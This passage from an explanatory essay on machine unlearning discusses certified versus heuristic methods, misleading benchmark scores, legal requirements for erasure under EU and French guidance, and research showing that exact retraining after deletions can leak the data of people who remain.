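times that of a single request. This is why the loss of accuracy levels off instead of growing. In tests on handwritten characters, removing all of one writer's data at a time, the method needed fewer steps than earlier methods for repeated requests. It was also more accurate than training with differential privacy, especially when the writers had contributed very different amounts of data.

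Together, the new certificates don't guarantee that the model resembles one retrained without all 30 people. They also hold only if people make their requests independently. If the employees of a firm all leave a service together, the company has to treat them as one group, and tests with membership inference attacks showed that certifying their requests separately may not protect the employees. The company must also withdraw each old model when it publishes a new one, which is impossible if people have downloaded the weights.

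Repeated deletion requests are a good reason for a company to hesitate over certified methods. They explain less about why deep networks lack proofs, because most attempts at such proofs already run into difficulty with the first request. Heuristic methods may also deteriorate over many requests, but they have no certificate that would show it.

### No retrained model to compare with

A certificate of unlearning compares the model with one retrained without the forget set, so nothing can be proved when nobody can say what the forget set is. This is the usual situation in concept unlearning. Marino and colleagues give the example of discrimination, where a model can learn a prejudice from many documents, none of which is clearly discriminatory by itself. If the bias arose because the training data contained too few people of some group, unlearning cannot correct it, because unlearning only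 removes data.

Marino and colleagues conclude that such problems make formal guarantees difficult or even impossible to specify. This is the best explanation of why proofs are missing for the removal of topics and abilities from language models, since better mathematics would not supply the missing definition. It does not explain why most methods for image classifiers also lack guarantees, because the forget set there is usually just a list of pictures.

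The difficulty of retraining large models also limits the use of proofs. A proof can be written without a retrained model, but researchers need one to check whether the proof's assumptions hold and to replace worst-case quantities with measured ones. Marino and colleagues write that in large applications it is computationally infeasible to measure how close unlearning comes to retraining, so researchers use substitutes such as accuracy or membership inference attacks. Dolgova and Stich trained 20 small networks to estimate how far retraining moves the weights, but nobody could do the same for a language model that takes months to train.

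### What benchmarks reward

According to Zhang and colleagues, methods without guarantees typically aim to make this difference as large as possible:

performance on the retain set − performance on the forget set

Subtracting a model's accuracy on the forget set from its accuracy on the retained set gives it a higher score for failing on the forget set, even where a retrained model would succeed. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, a retrained network recognised 81% of the forgotten images. If it recognised all of the retained images, it would score 19. A damaged network that recognised 95% of the retained images and none of the forgotten ones would score 95. Researchers who want a high score therefore have a reason to move away from the retrained model, which would be the standard for a certificate.

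Even Zhang and colleagues partly follow this habit in their experiments. They count unlearning as successful if accuracy on the forget set is no higher than the retrained model's and performance on the other data drops little. A network that misclassified every image in the forget set could therefore meet this criterion.

They also show that a model can change its answers and still retain much of what it was meant to forget. In a recovery attack, someone who has the unlearned model adjusts its weights by a limited distance and measures how much accuracy on the forgotten class returns. On CIFAR-10, the attack restored that accuracy almost to its earlier level in models unlearned by gradient ascent or an approximate Newton step. In models unlearned by fine-tuning on the retain set, it stayed close to that of the retrained network. Fine-tuning did worse when only part of a class had to be forgotten,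 and could even strengthen what the network knew about it.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion weights on text that had been altered to make it hard to learn from, then tried to remove one of the tasks. Retraining without that task lowered accuracy on it from 76% to 66%, but three unlearning methods (fine-tuning, gradient ascent and NPO) all raised it to about 80%.

This evidence shows that common scores can mislead, but it doesn't show that they cause researchers to neglect proofs. The 2023 competition estimated ε for each photograph instead of rewarding changed answers, and the teams still submitted heuristic methods, so better scoring may select better heuristics without producing proofs.

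### What the law asks for

Much of the field's purpose comes from the law. In the 2014 Google Spain case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people can require a search engine to remove links from the results for their name, for instance when the information is no longer relevant. The man who brought the case wanted to hide old newspaper notices about his debts. The notices stayed on the newspaper's website, so the remedy was closer to an output filter than to deletion.

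Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. It lets people demand the erasure of their personal data on certain grounds, such as withdrawn consent, but does not mention trained models. The US Federal Trade Commission dealt with models directly in its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. Everalbum had to delete the resulting models and algorithms as well as some of the data. The order did not have to define unlearning, because deleting a whole model leaves nothing to test.

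The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, concluded in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* that a trained model can contain personal data. It considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting someone's training data from it, deliberately or by accident, is "insignificant", taking into account all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. Regulators decide this case by case, and the Opinion sets no numerical threshold and requires no particular test.

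This threshold also differs from the test for unlearning, because it concerns what people can extract from a model rather than whether the model resembles a retrained one. A model that never memorised a person's data could be anonymous without any unlearning. The Opinion mentions unlearning only as one of many measures a company might take, for example after someone shows that a model repeats their data. If a company trained a model unlawfully, a regulator may order it to erase part of the data, or even the whole data set or the model. The regulator may consider whether a measure is technically and financially feasible, and whether the company could retrain instead.

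The French regulator, CNIL, gives more practical advice. CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024) told companies to consider retraining whenever it would not be disproportionate. The later version, CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), still calls retraining the most effective solution. Companies may collect requests and retrain periodically, but they normally have to answer each request within one month, or three in complex cases. Where retraining is disproportionate, CNIL recommends filtering the model's outputs, if the company can show that people can't get around the filters. It prefers filters that follow general rules against revealing personal data, rather than a blacklist of names, partly because a blacklist could help people work out who had objected.

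Two of its examples show that a company's duty to act depends on cost and harm. In the first, a public figure asks a company to erase them from a large language model trained on public sources. The company may in principle refuse because retraining is very expensive. In the second, a model for insurers reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim, and the company must in principle offer a solution.

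CNIL adds that if unlearning improves, companies may have to grant requests that they can now refuse. This could discourage a company from paying for research that would add to its duties, though there is no direct evidence that it does. *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision* (Shrishak, 2025), an expert report commissioned by the EDPB, also deals with these rights, but its views are not necessarily the Board's.

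Marino and colleagues identify six further uses for unlearning under the EU's AI Act: improving accuracy, reducing bias, resisting attacks that extract confidential data, removing poisoned data, preventing other harmful outputs, and complying with copyright law. The Act's requirements don't correspond to any value of ε, because it calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, and the reduction of certain risks as far as is technically feasible.

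For most of these uses, a certificate would be the wrong evidence. If a company removes wrong labels to make a medical model more accurate, it should measure the model's accuracy. If it removes poisoned examples, it should check whether the attack still works. For copyright, being close to a retrained model may not be enough, because a model retrained without pictures of Spider-Man could still learn to draw him from other material. Removal may also come too late. Marino and colleagues assume that if a company trained on works whose owners had opted out, removing them afterwards does not undo the violation.

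Courts disagree on whether a model contains the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models had reproduced song lyrics by memorising them. In the same month the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because the model did not store them. Neither judgment set a test for successful removal.

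None of these laws, rulings or guidelines sets a technical standard for unlearning. They created a demand for removal without requiring anyone to prove it, and several accept less when removal is expensive. This may have favoured fast methods without guarantees. But a legal standard would not have made the proofs easier, and a strict one might have led companies to retrain or to stop using personal data.

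### Promises to remove music

In August 2026 the lack of a standard became an issue in the music business. *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026) reports that AI developers reassure musicians by promising to remove their songs from a model later if they object. Chris Castle of the website MusicTechPolicy considers this promise practically fiction, and has started collecting research on unlearning so that musicians can check such claims. He distinguishes a promise to leave a song out of future training from proof that the song has been removed from an existing model.

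The distinction is sound, and a company can keep the first promise without any unlearning. But Houghton gives only the critics' side and does not name the companies or quote the contracts. Whether a company could keep the second promise depends on how it trained the model. If it trained a separate, removable part on each label's catalogue, as FlexOlmo does with its text collections, it could remove a whole catalogue exactly. If it mixed all the songs together, it would have to retrain or use a method whose results nobody can guarantee. Houghton advises musicians never to accept a promise of later deletion in place of consent or payment. A musician who relies on such a promise would at least need to know which of these methods the company would use.

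### Whether practice is what lags

One could also say that practice lags behind theory. Theorists have had a precise definition of successful removal since 2019, and the 2026 audit showed how far heuristic methods can fall short of it. On this view, researchers should stop calling these methods unlearning until they work, instead of waiting for theorists to explain them.

This is persuasive for simple models. CNIL notes that some models, such as support vector machines and certain clustering methods, explicitly contain training data, so companies can already act on erasure requests for them. Exact or certified methods exist for many of these models. Many organisations have trouble erasing even ordinary records. According to CADE's *EDPB report highlights gaps in implementation of the right to erasure*, some anonymise data instead of deleting it, and some struggle to delete it from backups.

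The argument is weaker for large language models, because theory offers companies little to adopt. A company can retrain the model, prepare removable parts in advance or train with differential privacy, which Marino and colleagues consider the safest protection against attacks that extract training data. Each must be in place before training or requires training the model again. No certified method exists for quickly correcting a finished model.

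Others might argue that the gap is closing. Zhang and colleagues count almost as many papers on certified methods for non-convex losses as for convex ones, and the newer proofs no longer need a smooth loss. They also bound how much of the forgotten knowledge someone could recover by changing a certified model's weights within a given distance. Ordinary tests miss this danger.

Progress in scale is much less impressive. A language model with 7 billion weights, small by current standards, is 350,000 times as large as Koloskova and colleagues' certified image classifier. Dolgova and Stich's argument suggests that larger experiments alone would not close the gap.

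### Whether retraining is the right standard

A more fundamental objection is that even perfect retraining can expose people who never asked for deletion, as Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) show in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*. Suppose a company publishes the median of five salaries: 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 thousand. The median is 50 thousand. Alice, who earns 70 thousand, then asks the company to delete her record, and the company recomputes the median without it, exactly as retraining requires. With an even number of salaries, the company publishes the lower of the two middle ones, which is now 40 thousand. Alice now knows that somebody else earns exactly 40 thousand, which she could not have learned from the first result.

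A median always reveals somebody's value, so one could blame the median instead of the deletion. Cohen and colleagues therefore construct a task that a company can perform privately as long as nobody deletes anything. In a simple version, patients are numbered from 1 to n, and the data set contains the numbers of the half who have some disease. An attacker adds 3n copies of every number. The company counts how often each number occurs and publishes, with a little noise, how many of these counts leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

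At first the true answer is 0. Each number occurs 3n times, or 3n + 1 times if the patient has the disease, so the remainder after division by 3 is 0 or 1. The attacker then deletes two copies of the number 7. If patient 7 has the disease, 3n − 1 copies remain and the remainder is 2, so the answer rises to 1. If not, the remainder is 1 and the answer stays at 0. Deleting a third copy makes the answer 0 in either case, which resets the test.

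The noise hides the answer for a single patient, but the attacker can test large groups in the same way. For a data set of n patients, about n such answers are enough to reconstruct almost all of it, unless the errors are of order √n, or around 1,000 for a million patients. In a stronger version of the attack, the number of records the attacker must control can grow arbitrarily slowly with the size of the data set. Any procedure that matches retraining after every request is vulnerable to this attack, however it works internally.

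The task is artificial, and the attacker has to see every published version. Nobody has shown that deletions from an ordinary image classifier leak this much. Marino and colleagues do mention a milder effect in real models, the privacy onion effect, in which removing some examples can make others easier to identify.

Retraining may not even protect the person who asked for deletion, if other people's requests depend on what a company has already published. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a public bulletin board. Suppose someone reads Alice's message and asks to delete Bob's record if it mentions Bob, or Charlie's if it doesn't. After Alice's message is gone, the other missing record still reveals whether Alice had mentioned Bob. *Forget Unlearning* concludes that deleted records can be private only if the existing ones are private too.

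Cohen and colleagues propose a definition that protects the people whose data remain. Under it, someone who sees the first result and then requests deletions should learn nothing about the remaining data beyond what follows from that result and the deleted records. A published sum satisfies this definition, because anyone who knows the old sum and the deleted value can work out the new sum. Stricter definitions would forbid even a sum, because they require that the deleted person have no effect on what others see of the system. Some existing unlearning methods already satisfy the new definition, so not all of them are vulnerable to the attack.

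But the definition does not require a company to remove anything. A company that ignored every deletion request and left its model unchanged would satisfy it, because nobody would learn anything new about the remaining people. The definition can therefore supplement a standard for removal but not replace one. A proof that covered both removal and the privacy of the remaining people would have to show more than current certificates do.
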